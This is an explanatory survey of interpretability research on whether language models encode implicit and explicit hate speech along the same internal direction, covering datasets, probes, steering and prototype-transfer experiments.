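# Do language models represent implicit and explicit harm along the same internal direction?

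## Implicit harm, explicit harm and directions inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To predict each token, it turns every token it has read into long lists of numbers. Researchers can recover a good deal about a text from those numbers with simple arithmetic, and harmfulness is one of the properties they look for. A developer who can detect harmfulness inside the model can monitor it and may be able to change how the model responds.

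Some harmful language is explicit, such as a slur or a threat, and anyone who knows the words can recognise it. Implicit harm contains no objectionable word, so a reader has to infer what the writer means. The question is whether a model represents both kinds along the same direction, meaning roughly the same line through the space of its internal activations. If it does, a detector built from insults, which are easy to collect, should also catch insinuation, which is much harder to collect. If it doesn't, the detector will miss a large share of real hostility.

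### What makes harm implicit

Explicit harm is content that is recognizably harmful from its wording alone, such as slurs, insults, threats or openly harmful requests. Implicit harm is content whose harmful meaning the reader must infer, as with coded terms, insinuation, stereotypes or irony. Most research comparing the two concerns hate speech, which attacks people for their race, religion, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

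*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case: "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". No word in the sentence is rude, but most listeners will take the speaker to mean that women are less qualified.

Linguists distinguish a sentence's semantic meaning, which is what its words and grammar literally convey, from its pragmatic meaning, which is what the speaker intends by it in context. *ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines implicitness as the distance between the two. In the paper's example, "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" may be an implicit complaint about a neighbour's voice, while "You are talking too loudly" makes the same complaint explicitly. Implicitness defined this way comes in degrees, and Wang and colleagues trained a model on 56,290 sentence pairs to score it. In each pair, one sentence hints at what the other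 states.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language (sarcasm, metaphor, circumlocution) that disparages a protected group or spreads prejudiced views of it. The paper sorts such messages into six categories, which covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in a sample from prominent American hate movements. The counts below come from its final collection of 6,346 implicit tweets. Another 80 fit none of the six categories.

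| Category | What it covers | A mild example | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Casting the majority as the real victims of racism | Calling the phrase "Black lives matter" racist towards white people | 1,538 |
| Incitement | Flaunting the unity or power of one's own group; praising hate groups and their ideas | Appeals to a "white brotherhood" | 1,269 |
| Inferiority | Implying that one group is worth less than another | Remarking that the best places to live happen to have white majorities | 863 |
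| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | Mock horror that Disney will have to hire Americans | 797 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Tying a group to crime, terrorism or other bad traits; falsifying history | Holocaust denial | 1,133 |
| Threats and intimidation | Hinting at lost rights or opportunities, short of open threats of violence | Demanding an end to all non-white immigration | 666 |

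The scheme mixes two kinds of description. Irony is a manner of speaking, while grievance is a message, and a tweet can easily be an ironic grievance. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, object that the categories lack a single criterion, and propose to classify messages by how the writer encodes the hostility. They began with 43 rhetorical devices, cut them to ten, had annotators label 200 Chinese posts, and kept the six commonest:

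- irony, where praise stands in for contempt;
- metaphor, such as comparing a group to animals;
- puns, including a harmless word that sounds like a banned one;
- argot, the private vocabulary of a community;
- abbreviation, such as "WPWW" for "White Pride World Wide";
- idiom, where a colloquial or regional phrase carries the disrespect.

These devices require different things of a reader, who has to learn an abbreviation only once but must work out irony each time. Some messages use no identifiable device. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 implicit tweets that their best classifier had missed, and 19% of them depended on an unstated link between clauses, as in "I like him and he's white".

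### Six datasets and how people labelled them

Experiments on implicit and explicit harm use a few public datasets. Three have a reputation for implicit content and three for explicit content.

ElSherief and colleagues built the Implicit Hate Corpus from tweets that American hate groups posted from 2015 to 2017. They first used an automatic classifier and two lists of slurs and swear words to remove openly hateful tweets. Three crowd workers then judged each remaining tweet, and the majority vote labelled 933 as explicitly hateful, 4,909 as implicitly hateful and 13,291 as not hateful. Trained research assistants assigned the six categories. To fill out the rarer ones, the team added tweets picked by a classifier and posts from two other datasets. Two annotators also wrote out the implied claim of each implicit tweet in plain words, which makes the corpus useful for testing whether a model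 can identify that claim.

ElSherief and colleagues borrowed from two datasets, including the Social Bias Inference Corpus, so their collection overlaps with it. Sap and colleagues assembled the corpus's 44,671 posts from joke forums on Reddit, a set of microaggressions (small everyday slights), earlier Twitter datasets and extremist sites. Three crowd workers per post judged whether it could offend anyone, whether its author meant it to, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Pairs of workers agreed about offensiveness 76% of the time. The corpus contains both plain abuse and insinuation, but nobody labeled the posts as implicit or explicit.

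A language model wrote the third collection. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a handful of sentences about a minority group, either neutral or subtly toxic, and had it write more like them. The result is 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half of them toxic. A statement is labelled toxic if the examples in its prompt were toxic, whatever GPT-3 produced. When people checked a sample, they judged 94.5% of the statements labelled toxic to be hate speech. For about 14,000 statements, the team also used an existing toxicity classifier to steer the choice of words, so that toxic statements would look harmless and harmless ones would look toxic. Only 1.8% of the whole dataset contains a slur, swear word or other profanity.

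For explicit harm, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. They searched Twitter for phrases that tend to occur near offensive remarks, such as "she is" and "gun control", and crowd workers labelled 14,100 tweets. A tweet counts as offensive if it contains any profanity or a targeted insult, "veiled or direct". This definition includes swearing aimed at no one, and 551 of the 4,640 offensive tweets have no target.

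*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, found by searching for words on lists of abusive terms. Three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. Workers also highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label, on average between five and six tokens in a post of about 23. The three content words they highlighted most in hateful posts appear in 30% of those posts. A classifier could therefore identify some of the hateful posts by memorising a very short list of words.

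For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences politely without changing the meaning, and paid others to check both the politeness and the meaning. The dataset covers 12,610 toxic sentences, and the typical rewrite makes one or two small changes, such as replacing an insult with "this person". Workers could decline sentences whose content was itself offensive, and the team left those out. The result is close to a set of matched pairs, in which the two texts share a topic and target and differ only in rude wording. A direction computed from these pairs may therefore reflect swearing much more than prejudice.

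### Where the line blurs

Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, follow common practice in treating the Implicit Hate Corpus and the Social Bias Inference Corpus as implicit, and OLID and HateXplain as explicit. These labels are only roughly right. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don’t Be Abusive!*, marked each of OLID's offensive tweets as explicit if it contained a slur or profanity and implicit otherwise. In the training portion they counted 2,901 explicit tweets and 1,499 implicit ones, so about a third of the offensive tweets contained no slur or profanity.

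The implicit datasets have the opposite problem. In *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) re-annotated samples from seven collections. They judged just over half of the supposedly implicit messages to be explicit in the samples from both the Implicit Hate Corpus (317 of 617) and ToxiGen (183 of 353).

Much of this disagreement comes from using two different tests. Caselli and colleagues, like Hartvigsen and colleagues, look for forbidden words, while Ocampo and colleagues ask whether the literal meaning is hateful. A flat assertion that some ethnic group is stupid counts as implicit under the first test because it contains no profanity, even though the reader has nothing to infer. The demand to end non-white immigration in the table above is arguably another example. Ocampo and colleagues also distinguish implicit hate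 from subtle hate, since a writer can hide an openly hateful term in a long, polite sentence.

The labels for harm are noisy too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain test posts on which a classifier had disagreed with the official label, and found the label problematic in 335. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole dataset, but it does mean that some apparent detector mistakes are annotation errors.

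These impurities make implicit and explicit harm look more alike than they are. If half of an "implicit" test set states its hostility outright, a detector trained on explicit hate can score well on it without recognising insinuation. Implicit examples in an "explicit" training set also help the detector score well. Random labelling errors, by contrast, mostly lower all scores.

### Three things that studies call harm

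All six datasets consist of statements for a model to read, such as a tweet about immigrants, whereas research on chat assistants usually concerns harmful requests. A request is harmful because of what a helpful answer would enable, so a polite question about chemistry can be harmful even though it insults nobody. Requests can also be explicit or implicit. A user can ask how to make a weapon outright, or hide the same request in a story or a series of innocent-looking steps. Because developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, a direction computed from requests may reflect the model's tendency to refuse as well as its recognition of harm.

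Other studies measure toxic text that the model itself writes. A model could use different internal mechanisms to recognise hostility and to produce it, so researchers need to test whether a result about one holds for the other. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model released in 2019. They learned a direction from comments the model read, then used it to change what the model wrote.

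Despite the similar name, "implicit bias" is a property of a person or a model, whereas implicit harm is a property of a text. Psychologists use "implicit bias" for automatic associations that a person may hold without endorsing or even noticing them. Language models have something comparable. Proskurina and colleagues note that earlier studies found that pretrained models give stereotyped associations a higher probability than anti-stereotyped ones. A model with many stereotyped associations might still be good or bad at spotting a stereotype in somebody else's tweet, and we can't determine which by measuring its bias.

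### Activations, probes and interventions

A model processes text in a stack of layers. It starts with one vector (a list of numbers) per token, and each layer adds an update to each vector. Part of the update brings in information from earlier tokens, and part transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for a token at a given layer is its activation, written h. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and each activation has 1,024 numbers.

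To compare whole texts, researchers need one vector per text. For models that read from left to right, Proskurina and colleagues use the activation of the last token, because it is the only one computed from the whole text. Lee and colleagues average the activations of all the tokens at the final layer, while other studies search the middle layers for the one where the classes separate best.

A direction is a vector of length one in this space. The simplest way to find one for harm is the difference in means. A researcher runs harmful and harmless texts through the model, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

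v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

u = v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and dividing by it gives u a length of one. The score of an activation h is the dot product h·u, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. If the method works, harmful texts get higher scores than harmless ones. A common measure of how well it works is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. Scores that are no better than chance give an AUROC of 0.5.

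Proskurina and colleagues keep the two class means separate and assign a new text to the mean that makes the smaller angle with its activation, h. This is nearly the same method, because it also scores the text along a single line. The length of h affects both comparisons equally, so the decision depends on the sign of h·(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the harmful and harmless means, each scaled to length one.

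A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label. In its commonest form it computes

P(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the vector w and the constant b until the predictions fit the labels. The trained w also points in a direction, though often a different one from u. The difference in means simply joins the centres of the two groups. Training can tilt w away from that line, for instance to avoid a dimension in which texts vary a great deal for unrelated reasons.

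Both methods pick up whatever separates the groups on average. If the harmful texts are also shorter, contain more swearing or mention religion more often, those differences enter the direction. The probe that Lee and colleagues trained on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic illustrates the risk. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and the words in the model's vocabulary that scored highest along its direction were nearly all obscenities. The usual remedy is to use matched pairs, in which the shared topic and target cancel in the subtraction.

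So far the model runs undisturbed. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·u

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes away from harm. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

In a toy example with activation h = (3, 4) and direction u = (1, 0), the score is 3. Steering with a = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's component along u, so every text scores zero after ablation.

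Lee and colleagues steered GPT-2 medium by subtracting a multiple of their probe's vector at the last layer, on 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extremely toxic continuations. An automatic toxicity score for the model's output fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.6, so the intervention had not simply broken the model. The experiment shows that a direction learned from text the model reads also affects the text it writes, but it did not test implicit and explicit toxicity separately.

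### What sharing a direction can mean

Suppose a researcher computes one direction, u_E, from explicit examples and another, u_I, from implicit examples. The claim that the model uses one direction for both kinds of harm could mean any of four things, and some of these may be true of a model while others are false.

Sharing a direction could mean that a probe transfers, so that a detector built from explicit harm also ranks implicit harm above harmless text. This requires only that the implicit examples and their harmless counterparts be far enough apart along u_E, relative to the spread within each group. A quite different direction might separate them better. The detector can also rank the texts correctly but fail in practice, if implicit texts score higher than harmless ones but still fall below the cutoff that worked for insults.

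A stricter reading of "the same direction" depends on the angle between the two directions. Their cosine similarity, u_E·u_I, is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.4 would be far from accidental in a space of 1,024 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Yet ablating u_E would still leave about 92% of the length of u_I (the square root of 1 − 0.4²).

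Sharing could also mean that the same sparse features fire. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each d is a dictionary direction, and almost all the strengths f are zero for any given text. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. Breaking directions into features can reveal structure that the angle between them doesn't show. Two directions with a moderate cosine might share a feature for hostility and each have one of their own, such as profanity for explicit harm and stereotypes for implicit harm. They might also point in partly similar directions without sharing any feature.

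Finally, a researcher can test whether an intervention transfers by steering along u_E or ablating it, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes on implicit inputs as it does on explicit ones. Of the four tests, only this one bears on whether the model uses the direction, since a probe can detect information that later layers don't use. The test needs a control, usually the same intervention with a random direction of the same length, because strong enough steering along almost any direction will change a model's behaviour.

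## Three answers, and what each predicts

A model might represent implicit and explicit harm along one general direction. A direction fitted on explicit harm might instead track mostly wording, and so miss implicit harm. Or the two kinds of harm might have separate but related directions. Few researchers have defended any of these answers for implicit and explicit harm specifically, so most of the support comes from work on toxicity in general, harmful requests, or unrelated concepts such as truth.

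### One general direction

On this view, a model learns harm as an abstract concept, and wording affects only how strongly a text triggers it. An insult scores high along the direction, an insinuation lower, and a harmless remark lower still. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats hate speech similarly. For its test set, GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as insinuation, stereotype or coded language while keeping the target and the prejudice. The paper counts the 375 rewrites that passed a manual check as "the same underlying hate".

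The expectation that a concept has a direction goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers only some. The strong version is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is very hard to refute, because showing that one concept has no direction doesn't rule out directions for others. The hypothesis therefore makes a harm direction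 plausible but doesn't guarantee one.

Results also depend on which concept the researcher looks for. The survey describes a model trained on Othello games, where probes for black versus white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. If a harm probe performs poorly, a defender of the general direction can therefore argue that the labels are at fault, since the model may track hostility where annotators marked rudeness.

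*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that pairs of texts that differ only in the concept all differ along the same line in the model's representation space. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. A general harm direction in the fullest sense would satisfy all three, for both insults and insinuations.

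*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models form concepts at this level of abstraction, based on tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, although the prompt never mentioned Texas. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Recognizing implicit harm also requires the reader to supply a concept that the text doesn't state. But the trace also showed a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning through Texas, and the published cases are successes from a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried.

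For harm itself, an early example is the toxicity probe that Lee and colleagues trained on GPT-2 medium in 2024, using 561,808 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They described the resulting vector as "an aggregate of all the relevant signals" that the model could use to classify a text as toxic. They then searched the model's weights for vectors that it adds to its activations and that point in a similar direction, and kept the closest 128. These vectors were fairly specialised. One promoted obscenities, another promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", and a third promoted words such as "shameful" and "coward".

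Steering with the obscenity vector alone reduced toxicity about 71% as much as steering with the probe's vector, and steering with the leading component of all 128 vectors reduced it about 89% as much. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives some support to each of the rival answers, since the probe's top words were nearly all obscene and the vectors behind it came in several kinds.

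Newer work gives the general direction better support, at least for requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 12 small models. The average AUROC was about 0.96 on two collections of harmful requests not used in the fitting. It was slightly higher when the harmless prompts superficially resembled harmful requests, so the direction must track more than alarming vocabulary. But both collections consist of openly harmful requests, so these results provide little evidence about insinuation.

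### Mostly wording

A sceptic can accept that a model understands insinuation and still expect a direction fitted on overt harm to miss it. Vocabulary most reliably separates insults from ordinary remarks, so it is likely to dominate the difference in means. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also learn to respond to text about men. A probe for hate could likewise learn to respond to slurs, crude phrasing or an angry register. An implied insult has none of these, so it should score close to harmless text.

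The cue can be more trivial than vocabulary. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every prompt in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, ends in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless instructions in the comparison set do. A classifier using only final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything, but a researcher who missed this difference would have found a direction that separated the sets very well by detecting full stops, and would have taken it for a harm direction.

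In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) defend the sceptical view for harmful requests. They report that probes fail on new datasets, and take this as evidence that probes learn "superficial patterns rather than semantic harmfulness", chiefly trigger words and the phrasing typical of instructions. For hate speech, Proskurina and colleagues note that existing detectors often rely on slurs, but the class averages they computed transferred between explicit and implicit hate.

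This answer describes only the direction a researcher finds. The model may or may not have another direction for implied harm. If it does, a probe trained on insinuation would find it.

### A family of related directions

The model's representations of the two kinds of harm could also overlap without being identical. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) with the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept lies in a linear subspace. A subspace can be a line, or it can be a plane or something larger that contains several directions at different angles.

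*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality. Some separate true from false statements in all domains, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these directions. If harm works the same way, a probe trained on insults would combine general hostility with profanity, while a probe trained on insinuation would combine the same hostility with stereotypes or irony. Each probe would then work on the other's texts to the extent that hostility dominates the mixture.

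The nearest equivalent for harm is *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), which reports 55 probe directions in a subspace with one dominant direction. Shah and colleagues divided harm into topics such as weapons and employment scams, so the result applies to implicit harm only by analogy.

### Is there one direction to share?

All three answers assume that explicit harm has a definite direction, but Llorente-Saguer has evidence against this. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer read the activations for the same prompts at the same layer in two ways. One used the activation of the last token after the model's chat formatting. The other took the largest value in each dimension across all the tokens. The harm directions from the two readings were about 73° apart on average (a cosine of 0.29), yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts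 under the other reading, with an AUROC above 0.90.

Removing the last-token direction lowered last-token detection by 0.19 to 0.40 but changed detection from the largest values by at most 0.02. If one set of harmful prompts can yield two nearly perpendicular directions, then a large angle between explicit and implicit harm may be only weak evidence that the model represents them differently. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method of reading, and that identifying the feature the model uses requires causal steering or a decomposition into sparse features.

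There is a mathematical side to this objection as well. At its last layer, a model assigns the next word y a probability

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector for the text so far and γ(y) is the vector for the candidate word. Park and colleagues observe that for any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged. The angles do change. Take two text vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Dividing the second coordinate by ten, while multiplying it by ten in the word vectors, gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.98. Training rewards only the predictions, so it does not settle which of these angles is the meaningful one.

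Even with the coordinates fixed, the angle between two probes can differ from the angle between the concepts they detect. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it out. Suppose a model represents one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. A probe that responds to the first concept and ignores the second must point along (0.8, −0.6), and a probe that responds to the second and ignores the first must point along (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is −0.6.

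In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that a claim about directions must specify the object (a probe's weights or a difference between means), where the researcher read it, and the measure of angle. They accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but want evidence that it is stable across training runs before anyone generalises from it.

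This version of the objection narrows the question but still leaves it answerable. A researcher can fix the layer, token position and method, then test whether the directions for explicit and implicit harm differ more than the directions from two explicit datasets do. A cosine of 0.3 between the explicit and implicit directions would be notable if the directions from two sets of insults had a cosine of 0.9, but not if theirs was 0.35.

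### Predictions

A toy model helps to compare the answers. Let g, w and p be three directions at right angles: general harm, overt wording, and whatever is peculiar to implied harm. The differences in means for explicit and implicit harm are then

v_E = a·g + b·w

v_I = c·g + d·p

and their cosine is ac / (√(a² + b²) · √(c² + d²)). If general harm dominates both, b and d are small and the cosine is close to 1. If the explicit direction is mostly wording, a is small and the cosine is close to 0. If all four numbers are equal, as they might be in a family of directions, the cosine is 0.5. A detector built on explicit harm would then place implicit texts half as far from harmless ones as it places explicit texts, which could be enough for useful detection. Yet ablating the explicit direction would leave 87% of the length of v_I, so a new implicit probe would hardly suffer.

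The table lists each answer's predictions for directions extracted by the same method. The last column covers steering implicit inputs along the explicit direction and explicit inputs along the implicit direction.

| Answer | Probe transfer | Angle | Implicit detection after ablating the explicit direction | Steering along the other kind's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general direction | Strong both ways, though implicit harm may need a lower cutoff | Small, about the same as between two explicit datasets | Collapses, even for a newly trained probe | Works both ways, about as well as a kind's own direction |
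| Mostly wording | Near chance from explicit to implicit; weak in reverse | Close to 90° | Barely changes | The explicit direction alters crude language but not insinuation; the implicit one has little effect on open abuse |
| A family of directions | Above chance but worse than within one kind, and uneven across types of implicit harm | Intermediate | Falls somewhat; a new probe recovers most of it | Works partly both ways, and best on a kind's own inputs |

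The fair baseline for a "collapse" in detecting implicit harm is how well explicit harm can still be detected after the same ablation. Removing a harm direction can leave much of the signal behind, even in the kind of data the direction was fitted to. When Llorente-Saguer removed one and fitted a new direction to the same kind of prompts, the average AUROC was 0.60 with the largest-value reading and 0.78 with the last-token reading.

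### Results that fit more than one answer

Successful transfer is the most common evidence for a shared direction, but it is weak. Both the general direction and the family predict it, and a wording detector can also transfer if the implicit test set contains overt abuse. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example from outside the field of harm. Probes for rhetorical questions transferred between two social-media datasets with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. But when probes from the two datasets ranked the same texts, the overlap between their top-ranked examples (the share of texts on either list that appeared on both) was often below 0.2. One probe gave higher scores to a rhetorical stance developed over a long argument, and another to the form of the question itself.

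Failed transfer doesn't settle the question either. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting lies told to please a user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. They take this as proof that a general direction existed and the narrower probes had missed it. But a joint probe for harm could succeed without any shared concept. In the toy model, w + p separates both explicit and implicit harm from harmless text even when g contributes nothing.

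An intermediate angle is consistent with a family of directions, but also with a general direction that profanity in the explicit data has shifted. The ordinary cosine can also mislead because it counts dimensions in which activations hardly vary. When Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by how much the test activations varied along each direction, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

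If adding a direction makes a chat model decline more requests of all kinds, steering will seem to work on both implicit and explicit harm, regardless of what the model recognised. Steering results also need not agree with probing results. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering along domain-specific truth directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly less confident. A general harm direction could behave the same way.

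Matched pairs can help distinguish a general harm direction from a wording detector. Suppose a researcher refits the explicit direction on openly hostile texts without profanity, each paired with a harmless text on the same topic and target. Much of the wording component should cancel, so a general direction should move closer to the implicit one and transfer better to implicit harm. If the original direction was nearly all wording, the refitted one should transfer poorly.

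## Does a detector built on one kind recognise the other?

Transfer is the easiest of these predictions to test, and Proskurina and colleagues have run the fullest test so far. They applied detectors built from implicit hate to explicit hate, and vice versa. They used two 12-layer models, BERT-base (109 million parameters), which reads a text in both directions at once, and OPT-125M (125 million), which reads from left to right. Both are very small by current standards, which made it practical to repeat the experiments with ten random seeds.

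The team first fine-tuned the models, training them further to label posts as hateful or not. They made four versions of each model, one for each of four datasets: the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), OLID and HateXplain. They then averaged the final-layer activations for 500 hateful posts and, separately, for 500 harmless ones. They classify a new post by which of these two averages, called prototypes, its activations are closer to in angle. Fifty posts per class worked nearly as well as 500.

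### Swapping the prototypes

In the experiment closest to our question, the test posts came from the dataset X on which the model had been tuned, while the prototypes came from a different dataset Y. Proskurina and colleagues report how much of the model's performance survives the swap:

retention = F1(X | prototypes from Y) / F1(X | prototypes from X)

F1 here means macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. Each class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share of posts deserving the label that receive it). Labelling posts by coin toss gives a macro-F1 of about 50%.

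The models tuned on OLID kept 95–100% of their performance whichever dataset supplied the prototypes. Prototypes averaged from implicit posts therefore classified OLID's tweets almost as well as prototypes averaged from OLID itself. Across all the test datasets, IHC prototypes preserved the most performance on average, followed by HateXplain prototypes. The weakest combination was SBIC prototypes on HateXplain posts.

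Two datasets of the same type were not reliably easier to swap, though they should be if type is what matters. For the implicit pair, IHC and SBIC, retention was 96.7% in BERT but only 64.0% in OPT. For the explicit pair, HateXplain and OLID, it was 90.1% in BERT and 72.4% in OPT. With each dataset's own prototypes, OPT scored 76% on IHC and 81% on SBIC, so keeping 64% of either score leaves it at about 50%, which is chance level.

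### An axis that training may have made

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that prototypes for implicit and explicit hate are interchangeable. This fairly describes many of their results, but those results come from models that had just been trained to separate hateful posts from harmless ones, and that training could have made the prototypes interchangeable.

Suppose that tuning on OLID pushes offensive tweets to +10 and harmless ones to −10 along one axis. SBIC posts, which the model never saw during tuning, might fall at +4 if harmful and −4 if harmless, and also differ by 1 along a second axis. The difference between the harmful and harmless prototypes is then (20, 0) for OLID and (8, 1) for SBIC, and the cosine between these is 0.99. The prototypes are interchangeable because one axis now dominates the final layer, but the original model might have represented insults and insinuation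 quite separately. Tuning on OLID also makes the swap more likely to work, since some of its offensive tweets contain no crude words and teach the model something about less overt hostility.

The paper doesn't test swapped prototypes in BERT and OPT before fine-tuning, which would be the obvious control. The closest it comes is a test of two guard models, which developers train to flag unsafe text. These were Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) and BLOOMZ-Guardrail (3 billion), neither of them tuned for this study. Classifying with prototypes gave a higher macro-F1 than the guard models' own verdicts on all four datasets, raising Llama Guard's score on SBIC from 52% to 70% and BLOOMZ-Guardrail's on IHC from 49% to 61%. So these models' activations contain information about implicit hate that their verdicts don't use. But each dataset apparently supplied its own prototypes, so the test didn't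 measure transfer between the two kinds of hate, and both models' safety training had already covered hateful or insulting text.

Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about untuned models in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*. One model they tested was NV-Embed, a version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that its developers had trained to turn texts into general-purpose vectors. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. After training on IHC, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 80% on IHC, 73% on SBIC and 77% on ToxiGen. A model can evidently represent implied hostility in a way that transfers across datasets without being tuned for hate. The paper calls this linear probing, but the classifier has a hidden layer and can draw curved boundaries, so its success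 doesn't establish that a single direction is enough. The experiment also didn't train a classifier on explicit hate alone.

Class averages also work in unmodified chat models, at least for harmful requests. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) averaged the last-token activations of safe and unsafe prompts at several layers, then measured distance from these averages, adjusting for how much the activations vary in each dimension. With four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, they reached average F1 scores of 86–90% on eight collections of prompts. The best dedicated guard model they tested reached 89%. These results apply to hate speech only by analogy, and here too, earlier training to decline harmful requests may have created the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts.

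### Different kinds of hate, or just different datasets?

In a second experiment, Proskurina and colleagues tuned a model on one dataset and tested it on another. They classified the test posts first with the classifier learned during tuning, then with new prototypes computed from the test dataset's own training posts. The table shows their published macro-F1 scores (in per cent), averaged separately for pairs of datasets of the same type and of different types.

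| Test posts come from | BERT, learned classifier | BERT, new prototypes | OPT, learned classifier | OPT, new prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset used for tuning | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Another dataset of the same type | 56 | 65 | 56 | 66 |
| A dataset of the other type | 57 | 65 | 57 | 68 |

The learned classifier's score drops by more than 20 points when it is tested on a new dataset. The drop is no larger when the test also switches between implicit and explicit hate. These are averages over only four datasets, and the labels for two of them are weakly supported, but the results make it hard to attribute a failed transfer to implicitness.

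New prototypes recover eight to eleven of the lost points. In the most extreme case, BERT tuned on HateXplain scored 43% on SBIC with its learned classifier and 71% with new prototypes. The activations still separated many of the hateful posts from the harmless ones, but the learned classifier's boundary was in the wrong place or at the wrong angle.

Other results suggest that the type of harm does matter. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained detectors on each of four general hate-speech datasets, including HateXplain. Their F1 scores averaged 76% on the other general datasets but only 50% on three implicit ones. Likewise, *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of fourteen languages, concludes that explicit or highly polarised hate transfers well even between distant languages, while hate that depends on culture and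 context remains difficult.

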